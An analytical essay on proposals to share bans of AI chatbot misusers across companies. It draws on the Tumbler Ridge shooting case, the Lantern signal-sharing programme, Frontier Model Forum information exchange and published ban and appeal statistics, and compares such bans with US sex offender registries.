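# Cross-Provider Bans on AI Misusers: Lessons from Offender Registry Research

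## AI account bans and why offender registries are a useful comparison

Companies that offer AI chatbots to the public ban users who break their rules. A ban closes an account, but the user can open a new one with the same company or a competitor. The remedies under discussion are shared lists of banned users, checks on users' real identities, and indefinite bans. Together these would create a cross-provider ban, in which one AI company decides to exclude a user and other AI companies also apply that exclusion or take it into account. Parts of such a scheme exist, but the full scheme does not.

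A cross-provider ban list would target misusers, meaning people a provider has found to have broken its usage rules in a harmful way, whether or not a court has convicted them of anything. There is hardly any research on what misusers do after a ban, but there is a great deal on people listed in sex offender registries. US states keep these registries of convicted offenders and, mostly since the 1990s, have made them public. Like a ban list, a registry attaches a lasting label to a particular person in the hope of preventing further harm. The effects of registries are therefore some evidence about what a ban list might do, though how much depends on how similar the two are.

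### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the secondary school, and then killed herself. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account, and the company banned it after human reviewers examined it. Staff considered alerting the police but decided against it, as OpenAI confirmed in CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained in a 26 February letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, that based on what they could see at the time, reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold for telling the police.

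OpenAI already had a system for spotting people who return after a ban (ban evasion), but it missed her second ChatGPT account. The company discovered the account only after the attack, when her name became public, and then reported it to the police.

O'Leary promised Solomon that OpenAI would strengthen its system for detecting repeat violators, prioritize finding the highest-risk offenders, and periodically reassess the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence. She gave no dates or targets for these changes. She also promised a direct contact point for Canadian police, referrals to local helplines for users in distress, and further work on OpenAI's looser criteria for police referrals, which no longer require a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account under those criteria if it came up today.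 She did not offer to tell other AI companies whom OpenAI had banned. Her closest offer was to help bring the industry together on best practices for police referrals.

Van Rootselaar's second account was also with OpenAI, so a list shared between companies would not have caught it. OpenAI had her earlier conversations, which is more than a competitor would be likely to receive through any list, and still failed to recognise her. The second account came to light through a name. This supports identity checks, provided that OpenAI had checked the name on both accounts. It is also unclear how much a police referral would have changed. According to CP24, officers had dealt with Van Rootselaar several times before the shooting and had apprehended her under the Mental Health Act more than once.

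The referral is nonetheless what the lawsuits are about. OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a US federal judge in California on 18 November 2026 to dismiss all 41 of them, as McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reported the next day. The plaintiffs are victims' families, survivors, the school district and the government of British Columbia, whose suit Moon (2026), in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, reported on 22 September. (OpenAI's lawyers had been arguing that any such case belonged in British Columbia, according to Proctor (2026), in *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. The province evidently preferred California.)

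The plaintiffs say that two of the employees who reviewed the account believed she posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. One plaintiff, Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California precedent that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten, and argues that ChatGPT acted as a therapist for some users. The defendants answer that neither they nor ChatGPT are licensed psychotherapists, that they had no duty to warn anyone, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it does books and video games. They also want to keep thousands of her messages to ChatGPT sealed. If the plaintiffs win, AI companies may have to tell the police more, but the claims, as McIntyre describes them, would not require the companies to tell each other.

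### Three proposals and their backers

A shared blocklist, identity verification and a lasting ban can each exist without the others, and support for them is uneven.

A shared blocklist is a record of banned people or accounts that several companies consult. In its strict form, a listing by one company means refusal by all. In its loose form, companies pass on a signal, such as an email address or an account identifier, and the recipient investigates for itself. No major AI company appears to have proposed the strict form in public. The loose form exists in places. Technology companies exchange signals about child sexual exploitation through a programme called Lantern, and the leading AI developers trade information about threats under a March 2025 agreement, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* outlines. (The Forum is a nonprofit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft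 founded in 2023.)

Most of the publicity for the strict form has come from people who fear it. Posts in July 2026 warned of a "shared ledger" kept by AI labs. It is unclear what prompted them, and no lab had announced such a plan, but existing information sharing between labs could have fed this fear. The Frontier Model Forum's *Privacy Notice* says that most of what its members exchange is technical, though in limited circumstances it may include online identifiers and information about users' prompts. This is the closest existing thing to a ledger, but the Forum describes only an exchange of threat information, with no common rule about whom to refuse. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three firms had begun using the Forum to detect suspected attempts by rival developers to copy their models by harvesting the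 models' answers.

Another possible source of the posts, though no evidence links them, is a proposal for an industry regulator that Fortune (2026) discussed on 21 July, the same week the posts appeared. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had suggested a standards body funded by the leading labs and modeled on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms and is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Trump administration was reportedly considering something similar. A reader who knew that FINRA can bar a broker from every member firm at once, and publishes the names of those it bars, might have imagined the same treatment for chatbot users, although FINRA bars people who work in the industry, not its customers.

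Identity verification means checking that an account belongs to a particular real person, usually with an official document and a photograph. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a privacy policy in June 2026 under which it may ask users to verify their age or identity "in certain circumstances", according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users*. The policy took effect on 8 July. Depending on the method, Anthropic may collect an image of a government document, a photograph or video of the user, and measurements of the face. The company says that it collects the minimum necessary and that users may get several attempts if a check fails, according to PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks*.

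The newsletter article *Your Anonymous AI Usage Is Coming To An End* argues that identity checks improve safety because people who generate fraud or seek help with weapons become traceable, which deters them. The checks plausibly do make misusers traceable, but whether this deters them is an empirical question, and the article assumes that it does. The article also gives sanctions screening, age rules and the restriction of more capable models as reasons for the checks, so a company that adopts them may not be mainly concerned with banned users. When the article appeared, Anthropic's checks did not cover Claude's business tiers or its API, the channel through which other software calls the model, and a misuser with some technical skill would presumably notice this gap.

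A lasting ban applies to the person and has no end date. Nobody seems to campaign explicitly for such bans, and they tend to arise by default. O'Leary promised to catch people who "seek to create a new account" after a ban for violent activity, but she mentioned no date after which they might legitimately return. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *Transparency Hub*, and it lets banned users appeal. But an appeal reviews the decision to ban, so it is poorly suited to someone who accepts that the ban was right in 2026 and thinks by 2031 that it has lasted long enough.

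People outside the AI companies have mostly demanded measures other than shared bans. In letters dated 3 December 2026, 21 US prosecutors asked OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others for five safeguards against gun violence, none of which was a shared ban, according to the Associated Press report in AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026).

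Of the three measures, identity verification is under way at one large company, the lasting ban is an unstated practice, and the strict shared blocklist has critics but no visible sponsor. The measures depend on each other. Without identity checks, a blocklist circulates email addresses that banned users have already abandoned, and a lasting ban mainly keeps out people honest enough to stay away. Identity checks at a single company don't stop banned users from going to its competitors. Anyone who wants the exclusion to hold across the industry will therefore tend to want all three measures, which together start to resemble a registry.

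### How US sex offender registries work

"The registry" can refer to two different measures, registration and notification. Registration requires convicted offenders to give their details to the police, who keep them on file. It is meant to help the police find a suspect quickly and to remind offenders that the police can do so. Notification makes some of that information public, now on a website, and relies on neighbours, parents and employers to take precautions. A state can have registration without notification, and several did for decades (California has kept a register since 1947). Researchers who separate the two have found that they have different effects on offending.

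Congress built the national system through three laws, each known by the name of a child. Two of the children had been murdered, and the third, Jacob Wetterling, was still missing when his law passed. A stranger had abducted him in Minnesota in 1989, when he was eleven. The Jacob Wetterling Act of 1994 required states to set up registries for people convicted of sexually violent offences and of crimes against children, or lose a tenth of a federal policing grant. Most registrants had to keep their address up to date with the police for ten years. The police could release information where public safety required it, but they did not have to.

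Megan's Law removed that discretion in 1996. Megan Kanka was seven when a neighbour in New Jersey killed her, and her parents had not known that he had earlier convictions for sexual offences against children. The 1994 federal text said that the authorities "may" release relevant information, and the new law changed "may" to "shall". In practice, this small change opened police records to the public, and states put their lists online as the web spread.

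The Adam Walsh Act of 2006 set a common minimum standard and sorted registrants into three tiers:

- Tier I registrants stay on the registry for 15 years and report in person once a year.
- Tier II registrants stay for 25 years and report every six months.
- Tier III registrants stay for life and report every three months.

The tier depends mainly on the offence of conviction. Congress did not require anyone to assess how likely the person is to reoffend, although states may do so under their own laws, and many have kept systems that differ from the federal one. A registrant who fails to register or update the entry can be committing a separate crime, punishable under federal law by up to ten years in prison. A banned chatbot user who opens a new account usually risks only another ban.

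None of this excludes anyone by itself. Exclusion came through other laws that states and towns added, which banned registrants from living near schools or parks and from holding certain jobs. Some of these laws extended to the internet and led to actual account bans. A 2008 New York law required registrants to hand over their email addresses and screen names, which the state gave to social networks so that they could remove the accounts. By the end of 2009, Facebook and MySpace had removed more than 3,500 New York registrants in total, according to Andrew Cuomo, then the state's attorney general. This was a working shared blocklist, maintained by the state and limited to people with a criminal conviction.

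### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

| Feature | Sex offender registry | Cross-provider AI ban | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who carries the label | A known, named person | An account; a known person only after an identity check | Holds if identity checks exist |
| How long it lasts | 15 years, 25 years or life | No stated end | Holds |
| Exclusion | From homes, jobs and some websites, through added laws | From AI services | Holds in part |
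| Ground for listing | A criminal conviction | A company's finding that someone broke its rules | Fails |
| Who decides | Legislatures and courts | A private company | Fails |
| What happens next | Police keep watch on the person | The company blocks access and may lose sight of the person | Fails |
| Who is on the other side | Individuals | Individuals, but also groups and states | Fails for groups and states |

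The lack of a conviction affects how a ban list can be evaluated, as well as its fairness. Because a court has found against every registrant, researchers studying a registry can mostly assume that the people on it did what the listing says, and examine only how being listed affected them. They could not assume this about a ban list, where some unknown share of the people would be false positives who did not do what the listing says. Any harm the list did to those people would count against it, with no gain in safety to offset the harm.

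Registered offenders go on living in the community, and the police know their addresses. If registration reduces reoffending, one likely reason is that registrants expect to be caught. A ban gives up this advantage. After OpenAI closed Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, it had no new conversations to review under the identity it knew, and anything she did on her second account appeared to come from a different user. Good results for registration therefore can't be assumed to apply to bans, which lack the monitoring that may have produced those results. Studies of notification and of housing or job restrictions are more comparable, because those measures also exclude people. A company could imitate registration more closely by leaving a suspect's account open and reviewing its activity, but it would then be knowingly serving someone it considers dangerous, a decision few companies would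 want to defend later.

Outcomes are also easier to measure for registries than for account bans. Criminologists measure recidivism, which is reoffending by someone already convicted, through arrest and conviction records, and a registrant who reoffends and gets caught appears in them. Companies can count the bans they issue and the evaders they catch, but not the banned users who return under a new name and behave quietly enough to be missed. The second ChatGPT account went undetected until the police released a name. The best reason to compare bans with registries is that registry outcomes have been recorded for large numbers of people over decades.

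The comparison is of little use for misusers who work for an organisation. The day after a ban, an organisation can have a new employee with valid identity documents take over, which no one on a sex offender registry has been able to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and the operators include suspected state-sponsored groups, commercial spyware vendors and state propaganda institutions, as well as financially motivated criminals. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and warns that they are not typical misuse, so they can't be used to estimate what share of all misusers work for an organisation.

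## How companies share information about banned users

For a ban at one company to affect a user elsewhere, the first company must detect the misuse, decide that it deserves a ban, choose details that identify the user and upload them to a shared system. A second company must then match those details to one of its own users and act on the match. AI developers have no known shared list of banned individuals, so the best evidence on these steps comes from Lantern, a program for exchanging signals about child sexual exploitation that has run since 2023 and has published figures for each year. The leading AI developers also exchange information under their March 2025 agreement, but they have disclosed much less about it.

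### Who takes part in Lantern

At the end of 2025, 28 technology companies and three financial institutions belonged to Lantern, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*. The coalition, which runs the programme, is an industry association that works against child sexual exploitation online. Applicants must show that they have staff who can investigate signals by hand, and that they tell users in their privacy policies how they share information. They then sign a legal agreement with the other participants. Eight of the 31 members, including Adobe, Cloudflare, Quora and Zoom, were not yet contributing regularly.

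Meta and Microsoft, which both develop AI models, take part in Lantern, but the cases the Tech Coalition describes involve their social media and gaming accounts, not chatbot accounts. Participants shared 5,641 signals about AI-generated abuse material in 2025, up from 327 the year before. All of these were web links from social media companies, most commonly to "nudify" services that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. In 2026, the coalition wants to recruit more companies that offer AI products, and it plans a working group for them. It isn't established whether OpenAI or Anthropic takes part.

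### The steps of a shared ban

Large services can't pay people to read everything, so software does most of the detecting, and it makes mistakes. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Meta's automated moderation was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts in error, and that users could often appeal only through more AI. A user banned by mistake loses access to one company's services, but if that company shared every ban, the user could also lose accounts at companies that had never seen anything wrong.

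Next, someone has to decide whether the flagged activity breaks the rules, and how badly. Lantern requires a manual review before a company uploads anything. It also accepts only violations of rules against child sexual exploitation, which makes the decision easier because companies broadly agree on those rules, though the coalition warns that some of its categories cover conduct that breaks a platform's rules without being illegal. AI misuse is much more varied. A person who asks a chatbot for working malware may be a criminal or a security researcher, and one company may ban people for violent or sexual fiction that another allows. A company that sees only a record of the ban can't tell whether the person meant harm or whether the conduct would break its own rules.

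Any choice of identifiers risks missing banned users who return or flagging the wrong people. Email addresses and usernames are easy to change, so matching on them misses the people who most want to return. Internet addresses and devices are harder to change, but households, universities and internet cafés share them, and people sell old phones. Names are not unique. BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights that assessed Lantern before its launch, noted that a signal may contain personal details such as a name, date of birth, gender or contact information. The coalition now encourages companies to share several signals about the same offender because this makes a match more likely, but it also circulates more personal data about someone who may turn out to be innocent.

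Companies shared 983,602 signals through Lantern in 2025, and only 6,941 of them (0.7%) were account information. The rest were 574,702 web links, 369,230 hashes (digital fingerprints of images and other content), and 32,729 keywords and prompts for AI models. This limits Lantern as a precedent for a ban list, which would consist entirely of account information. A reviewer can open a link to see whether the material is abusive, but can't tell from an email address whether its owner has done anything wrong.

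To upload a signal, a Lantern participant has to meet several conditions:

- The law permits the sharing.
- Lantern's legal agreement allows it.
- The signal concerns a violation of the company's rules against child sexual exploitation.
- The company's public terms and privacy policy cover it.
- Sharing is necessary and proportionate to the possible violation.

Every signal also carries at least one tag from a common vocabulary so that recipients know what it is about. Since 2025, when a suspect is a minor, companies have had to check again that there is a good basis for sharing and send the signal only to the company it directly concerns. Uploaded signals can still be old or lack context. The coalition wants more signals about recent events, since older ones tend to point to activity recipients have already found and dealt with.

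Matching can miss a banned person who has changed every detail on the list, or flag an unrelated person who shares one. Lantern's matching is also only partly automated. In 2025, five participants connected their own software to the database, 22 used its user interface, and four had not finished setting up access.

Lantern's most important rule covers the last step, when the receiving company decides whether to act. Recipients must carry out their own review and may act only if they find a violation of their own policies. Lantern does not support automated enforcement. In one case that the coalition published to show how this can work, Meta identified a 17-year-old in Brazil who appeared to have coerced at least two girls into producing abuse material, and shared his Discord usernames and some links. Roblox, a gaming platform, used these to find and remove alternate accounts linked to a user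 it had previously banned. Discord also found and banned accounts. Roblox therefore caught ban evasion using another company's information, which is what supporters of a cross-provider ban would hope for. However, the coalition chose this case, and it doesn't publish those where a signal produced no result.

But the rule also means that Lantern can't do the main thing a strict ban list would do, which is block someone who arrives at a second company with a clean account. That person has broken none of the second company's rules yet, so a review would find nothing. Manual review is also slow. Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026, while Lantern's participants together shared about 19 pieces of account information a day in 2025. AI companies would presumably share only their most serious bans, but they would have to be very selective for anyone to investigate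 each one by hand.

### Why hashing an email address gives weak privacy

A company that doesn't want to hand over its users' email addresses can hash them first. A hash function turns any input into a string of fixed length (64 characters for SHA-256, a common one). The same address always gives the same string, and there is no known practical way to run the calculation backwards. Company A can therefore upload the hash of a banned user's address, and company B can hash its own users' addresses and look for matches. In theory, B learns only about people who are already its users.

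Hashed email addresses can be identified without reversing the hash, because email addresses are easy to guess. Anyone who gets hold of the hashed list can check whether a particular colleague or ex-husband is on it by hashing that person's address, which takes one calculation. They can also hash the billions of real addresses exposed in data breaches and see which ones appear on the list. A single modern graphics card can compute billions of SHA-256 hashes per second.

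Password databases defend against this by mixing a different random value into each hash, but then two companies could no longer get the same string from the same address. The companies could instead mix in one secret key that they all hold. This stops outsiders who steal only the list, but not an employee with access to the key. A more sophisticated method, private set intersection, lets two companies find the entries they have in common without seeing the rest of each other's lists. A participant can still submit guessed addresses and see which ones match, unless someone limits and monitors the queries.

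Hashing also makes matching more sensitive to small differences in how an identifier is written. Gmail delivers mail for jane.doe and janedoe to the same inbox, but the two addresses have different hashes, so companies need to agree on a standard form before hashing. Lantern's published hashes identify content, not people, so they are not evidence about hashing users' identifiers.

### What Lantern's figures mean

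The coalition publishes both annual and cumulative figures, which are easy to confuse. The table shows the actions that companies reported taking with the help of Lantern signals, in addition to any taken by the company that uploaded the signal. The 2024 figures come from the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*, and the 2023 figures are the cumulative total minus the later years.

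| Action against | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 30,989 | 102,082 | 31,504 | 164,575 |
| Web links | 389 | 135,077 | 27,646 | 163,112 |
| Pieces of content | 1,293 | 7,048 | 17,778 | 26,119 |

A summary page, the Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report*, opens with a sentence about 2025 that ends with "over 350,000 platform enforcement actions". That number is the sum of the whole last column. The sum for 2025 alone is 76,928. (The full report also gives the 2025 account figure as 31,485 in one place, a difference too small to matter.)

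The number of signals rose from the nearly 300,000 that the Tech Coalition reported for 2024 to almost a million in 2025, while actions against accounts fell by 69%. The coalition cautions that year-to-year changes partly reflect how companies process signals and track results. Reporting results is voluntary, and the coalition treats its figures as a minimum. It also says companies shared less account information than the year before, which may explain some of the fall. In any case, the number of signals is a poor measure of how much a sharing scheme achieves.

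There were still more than four account actions in 2025 for every piece of account information shared. One lead can expose several accounts, and shared links and content hashes can also lead to accounts. In one case, Meta's signals helped Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, find 18 accounts linked to suspected sales or purchases of abuse material. Block closed the accounts, banned the users and reported them to the authorities. The coalition doesn't publish how many of the actions were mistakes, how many the recipients would have taken anyway, or how many of the banned people came back. Lantern is good evidence that rival companies can run such an exchange for years, but without these numbers it is hard to tell how much abuse it prevents.

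### Retention, audits and the BSR assessment

Lantern's data retention policy sets a schedule for deleting signals, but the Tech Coalition's report doesn't give the retention periods. Participants deleted 44,210 signals in 2025, of which 453 were account information. Some deletions follow the schedule and others may be corrections. The coalition doesn't separate the two, so the total can't be used to estimate how often signals are wrong.

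Only the company that uploaded a signal can remove it. If Discord found that a signal from Meta pointed to the wrong person, it could leave feedback, but the signal would stay until Meta withdrew it. Someone wrongly listed therefore depends on the company that made the mistake to correct it. After a deletion, the coalition keeps only the date and the type of signal. This helps protect privacy but makes past errors harder to study.

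The coalition commissioned BSR's human rights assessment in 2023, before the launch. The assessment covered privacy, freedom of expression and discrimination, and drew on the UN's principles for business and human rights. BSR recommended a robust process for checking the quality of signals and an advisory board with a range of expertise. It also suggested looking into outside audits and access for trusted researchers as the programme matured. Participants now complete training and a compliance review every year, and all 30 eligible participants did so in 2025. But the coalition runs these reviews, and its 2025 report describes no outside audit of the signals. Such an audit would matter most for a list of people, because a company can follow every procedure and still upload the wrong name.

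BSR later carried out two narrower reviews for the coalition. One covered AI-generated abuse material, and in it BSR observed that more of the offenders were likely to be minors. The other covered the admission of financial institutions, and there BSR started from the principle that access to financial services is a key human right and a gateway to others. Access to AI models does not have that status today, but if people come to need them for ordinary work, exclusion by every provider would become more like losing a bank account than losing a gaming profile.

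### What AI developers share with each other

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, share information voluntarily and in private. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of shared information. Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorized access to models or to manipulate them. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

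Most misusers do not fit these categories well. Van Rootselaar had ordinary access to ChatGPT, and one user's conversations about violence are not a flaw in a model, an attack on it or a dangerous new ability. On a plain reading, the agreement gave OpenAI no reason to tell the other members about her account.

Information about individuals could fall under the second category, where the Forum gives "potential threat actors" as an example of what members may share. In the security industry, a threat actor can be a person, a criminal gang or a government unit, and investigators often know it only by a label they made up. Anthropic, for instance, refers to those it catches by internal group designators, and says it shared intelligence from its 2026 cases with industry partners where appropriate. The Forum has not said whether its members name individuals, but its privacy notice allows for online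 identifiers in limited circumstances, so one cannot assume that members never share information about particular users.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) gives more detail. It lists nine permitted uses of shared information, including "threat actor profiling" and improving systems for detecting misuse. A member could presumably use a shared indicator to find an account and then ban it, but the list does not mention refusing a user because another member has done so. The Forum's slides for a government workshop two days later do not include threat actors among their examples of threats, but this is weak evidence because slides omit a lot.

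The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, lists security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols as examples of what members have shared. It also announces a plan to try sharing with frontier developers outside the Forum. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, had found the details of how members implemented and used the agreement unclear. The list of permitted uses clarifies some of these details. Unlike Lantern, the Forum still doesn't publish counts, so outsiders can't tell how many items its members exchange each year.

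The members come closest to sharing information about customers in their work against model copying. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google work through the Forum to detect copying by Chinese competitors. To detect it, they have to recognise particular customers, some of whom use fake accounts. The companies have a clear reason to cooperate here first, since the copying threatens their own business as well as public safety. But the effort is aimed at rival companies, and Bloomberg describes no agreement on whom to ban.

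The law may be holding back a wider exchange. In June, the Forum's executive director asked Congress for clearer guidance on what security information companies can share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on model copying would be especially valuable (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). If the Forum's lawyers are unsure about sharing signs of industrial copying, they would probably be more nervous about a joint decision to refuse individual customers.

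### A signal, a verdict or a risk score

Through Lantern, companies share signals about users, and each company decides how to respond. Under a stricter shared blocklist, companies would share their ban decisions, and every other company would apply them automatically. A third option is a risk score that combines reports from several companies into one number.

In January 2022, Phil Spencer, who then ran Microsoft's Xbox business, told Kara Swisher on the New York Times podcast *Sway* that he would like a ban on one gaming network to apply on others, though he admitted this would be hard for the industry to do. He also suggested a milder version, letting players carry their personal block lists from one network to another. This avoids most of the difficulties, because a player's block list affects only whom that player plays with. The industry-wide ban does not appear to have gone any further.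 Microsoft now acts on Xbox accounts through Lantern, whose rules prohibit automatic bans.

A shared verdict stops a banned person before they do anything at the next company. It is also cheap, so a small AI company with no investigators could use it. But every participant adopts the mistakes and the rules of whichever company bans most readily. Suppose a thief breaks into someone's chatbot account and uses it to write phishing emails. A second company that received only a signal would look at the victim's account, find nothing and leave it alone. If the companies shared verdicts instead, the victim would lose access at every participating company, and a successful appeal at the first would help only if the correction reached all the others.

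A risk score lets each company choose its own threshold, but it can count the same evidence twice. If each reported ban adds 40 points, a user whom Company A bans by mistake has a score of 40. Company B refuses anyone with 40 or more, so it turns him away and reports its own ban, which raises his score to 80. Company C, which set its threshold at 70 to be cautious, now refuses him too. It believes that two companies found him dangerous, when only Company A looked at what he did. A well-designed score would exclude bans based on other companies' reports, but someone would have to track the reason for every ban. The user would also find a number harder to contest than an accusation.

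Signals are the safest choice for the person on the list, but they do little about someone who has not yet misbehaved at the second company. That company could partly address this by admitting the person and monitoring the account more closely for a time, much as police monitor people on offender registries. But it would then be reading the conversations of someone who has broken none of its rules, based on another company's report.

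### Confidential and public lists

Lantern's database is confidential, and only participants the coalition has approved can search it. This protects people on the list from employers, neighbours and blackmailers, and keeps offenders from learning which of their details companies have flagged. But people can't contest a listing they don't know about. The coalition checks that participants' privacy policies explain how they share information, though its report doesn't mention telling individuals when one company has sent their details to others.

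A public list would solve this problem and let journalists and researchers look for errors, but it has few other advantages. Public registries rely on neighbours to take precautions, and it is hard to think of a precaution that a banned chatbot user's neighbours could take. A public list would also expose people to all the consequences of an accusation that no court has tested. Publishing only hashed email addresses would hardly help, since anybody could hash the addresses of people they know and look for matches.

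A private list can provide most of the benefits of a public one. Companies could notify users whose details they share, and independent auditors could check a sample of listings against the original evidence. Notifying users would warn some real offenders, so companies would sometimes need to delay it, for instance during a police investigation. The warning matters less for most bans, because a person whose account has just closed already knows that the company has caught them.

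## Who gets listed, and how often wrongly

Sharing a ban is useful only if the first company banned the right person. Before a state puts someone on an offender registry, a court has normally convicted them, either because the prosecutor proved the charge beyond reasonable doubt or, far more often, because they pleaded guilty. Courts make mistakes, and some innocent people plead guilty to avoid a longer sentence. But registrants at least knew the accusation and could answer it, usually with a lawyer's help, before they were listed. A chatbot user, by contrast, may first learn of the accusation when their account stops working.

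### What leads to a ban

Anthropic uses versions of Claude as classifiers to monitor users' conversations with Claude. Each classifier looks for a particular type of violation, and several can run on the same conversation, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). The company then acts against some accounts, but the report's overview does not state how often a person checks the evidence first.

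OpenAI described its process in more detail in its EU report for 2024. It wrote that an automated system recorded each account's violations, sent warnings, and could close the account after repeated misuse. Trained staff had typically reviewed the individual violations behind a closure, and a person read each appeal. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (May 2026) is worded more loosely. Staff "may review" flagged content, and the company "may reassess" a decision when a user appeals. The newer wording commits OpenAI to little, though it doesn't show that the company reviews less than it did.

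The evidence behind a ban also varies in quality. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the US clearinghouse for child abuse material in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matches with known material and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for uncatalogued material. A hash match is strong evidence about the image, while a classifier's flag is an estimate that may be wrong. If a shared list recorded only "child safety violation", the companies receiving it could not tell which kind of evidence was behind a ban.

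Some bans result from errors that involve no judgement about the user. On 5 June 2026, OpenAI announced that an "issue" had caused it to suspend some accounts incorrectly, according to a copy of its status notices in IsDown's *Some users may experience issues accessing ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). It posted this at 3.19 pm and reported at 7.09 pm that it had restored access. Automatic sharing of bans could have spread the error to other companies well before then.

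### Ban and appeal counts

Anthropic publishes totals for bans, appeals and successful appeals every six months. The figures below come from the August 2025 edition of its hub (covering January to June 2025), the January 2026 edition (July to December 2025) and the current edition.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per appeal | Reversals per ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
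| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

The last column includes a mistaken ban only if the user appealed and won, so Anthropic's error rate in late 2025 may have been higher than the one ban in 850 that was reversed. There were only 52,000 appeals against 1.45 million bans. People who lose a free account may find it easier to open another than to appeal. Others may not know that they can appeal, or may expect to lose.

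The share of appeals that end in reversal doesn't measure how often bans are wrong. People who believe the company has wronged them are presumably more likely to appeal, which would make appealed bans mistaken more often than average. Someone who runs a thousand fake accounts may never appeal, and those bans add to the total without showing how Anthropic treats ordinary users. A reviewer may also uphold a mistaken ban because the record looks bad, or reverse a correct one to give the user a second chance. Some appeals decided in one period concern bans from the period before.

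The totals leave the number of wrongful bans very uncertain. If every unappealed ban in the first half of 2026 was correct, Anthropic wrongly banned about 42,000 accounts. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, it wrongly banned about 1.2 million. The true number could lie outside this range, since both calculations assume that the reviewers decided every appeal correctly.

In 2026, bans rose about eightfold from the previous half-year, and reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or become better at admitting them. One large batch of bad bans could also explain the increases. The hub doesn't list reasons for bans or reversals, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

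Many of the 11.4 million would not belong on a list of dangerous people. Anthropic's total includes breaches of its terms of service and supported-region rules, so a person who used Claude from a country where the company doesn't offer it counts the same as one who used it for extortion. The August 2025 edition mentioned only the Usage Policy as a ground for enforcement. The January 2026 edition added the others, and it's unclear whether the counting method changed too. Any company that shared its whole ban list would be sharing mostly irrelevant entries, or at least outsiders couldn't rule that out.

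OpenAI's equivalent page, *Trust & transparency*, is less informative about bans and has no headline total for bans or appeals. For January to June 2026, it lists 126,597 reports to the child abuse clearinghouse, 620 government requests for user data other than content, 146 for content, and 28 emergency requests. OpenAI puts its European moderation data in separate spreadsheets. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company may count a warning as a suspension of service, so a count of suspensions may include people who never lost access.

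The European Commission reported that users of online platforms in the EU have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own procedures and won 30% of the time. Anthropic reversed a much smaller share of appealed bans. This could mean it bans more accurately or is harder to persuade. The Commission's figure also includes decisions about individual posts, where a platform gives up less by reversing a decision.

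### How to measure mistakes

A company can measure its error rate by having people rejudge a random sample of its decisions, including those nobody appealed. Meta does this for content it has removed from Facebook and Instagram to estimate precision, the share of removals that were correct.

The error rate also depends heavily on the denominator. Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content that people produced in the third quarter of 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). But it removed less than 1% of content in total, and its precision, as quoted by Social Media Today, was only "more than 90%" on Facebook and "more than 87%" on Instagram. Up to one in ten Facebook removals, and up to about one in eight Instagram removals, were therefore mistakes. The number of false positives more than doubled in the following quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity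 Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

These figures cover posts and other content, so they can't be applied to accounts. But an AI company could run the same kind of check on its bans, and other companies could reasonably ask for the result before acting on any of those bans.

### Why rare misuse produces false flags

Most flags from a very accurate detector can still be wrong if dangerous misusers are a small enough share of all users. Nobody knows this share, called the base rate, for any chatbot, so the numbers that follow are invented.

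Suppose a service has one billion users and 10,000 of them are dangerous. Its detector catches 90% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else, or one in 10,000. It correctly flags 9,000 people. But 999,990,000 users are not dangerous, and 0.01% of them is 99,999. The share of flags that are right is:

9,000 / (9,000 + 99,999) ≈ 8.3%

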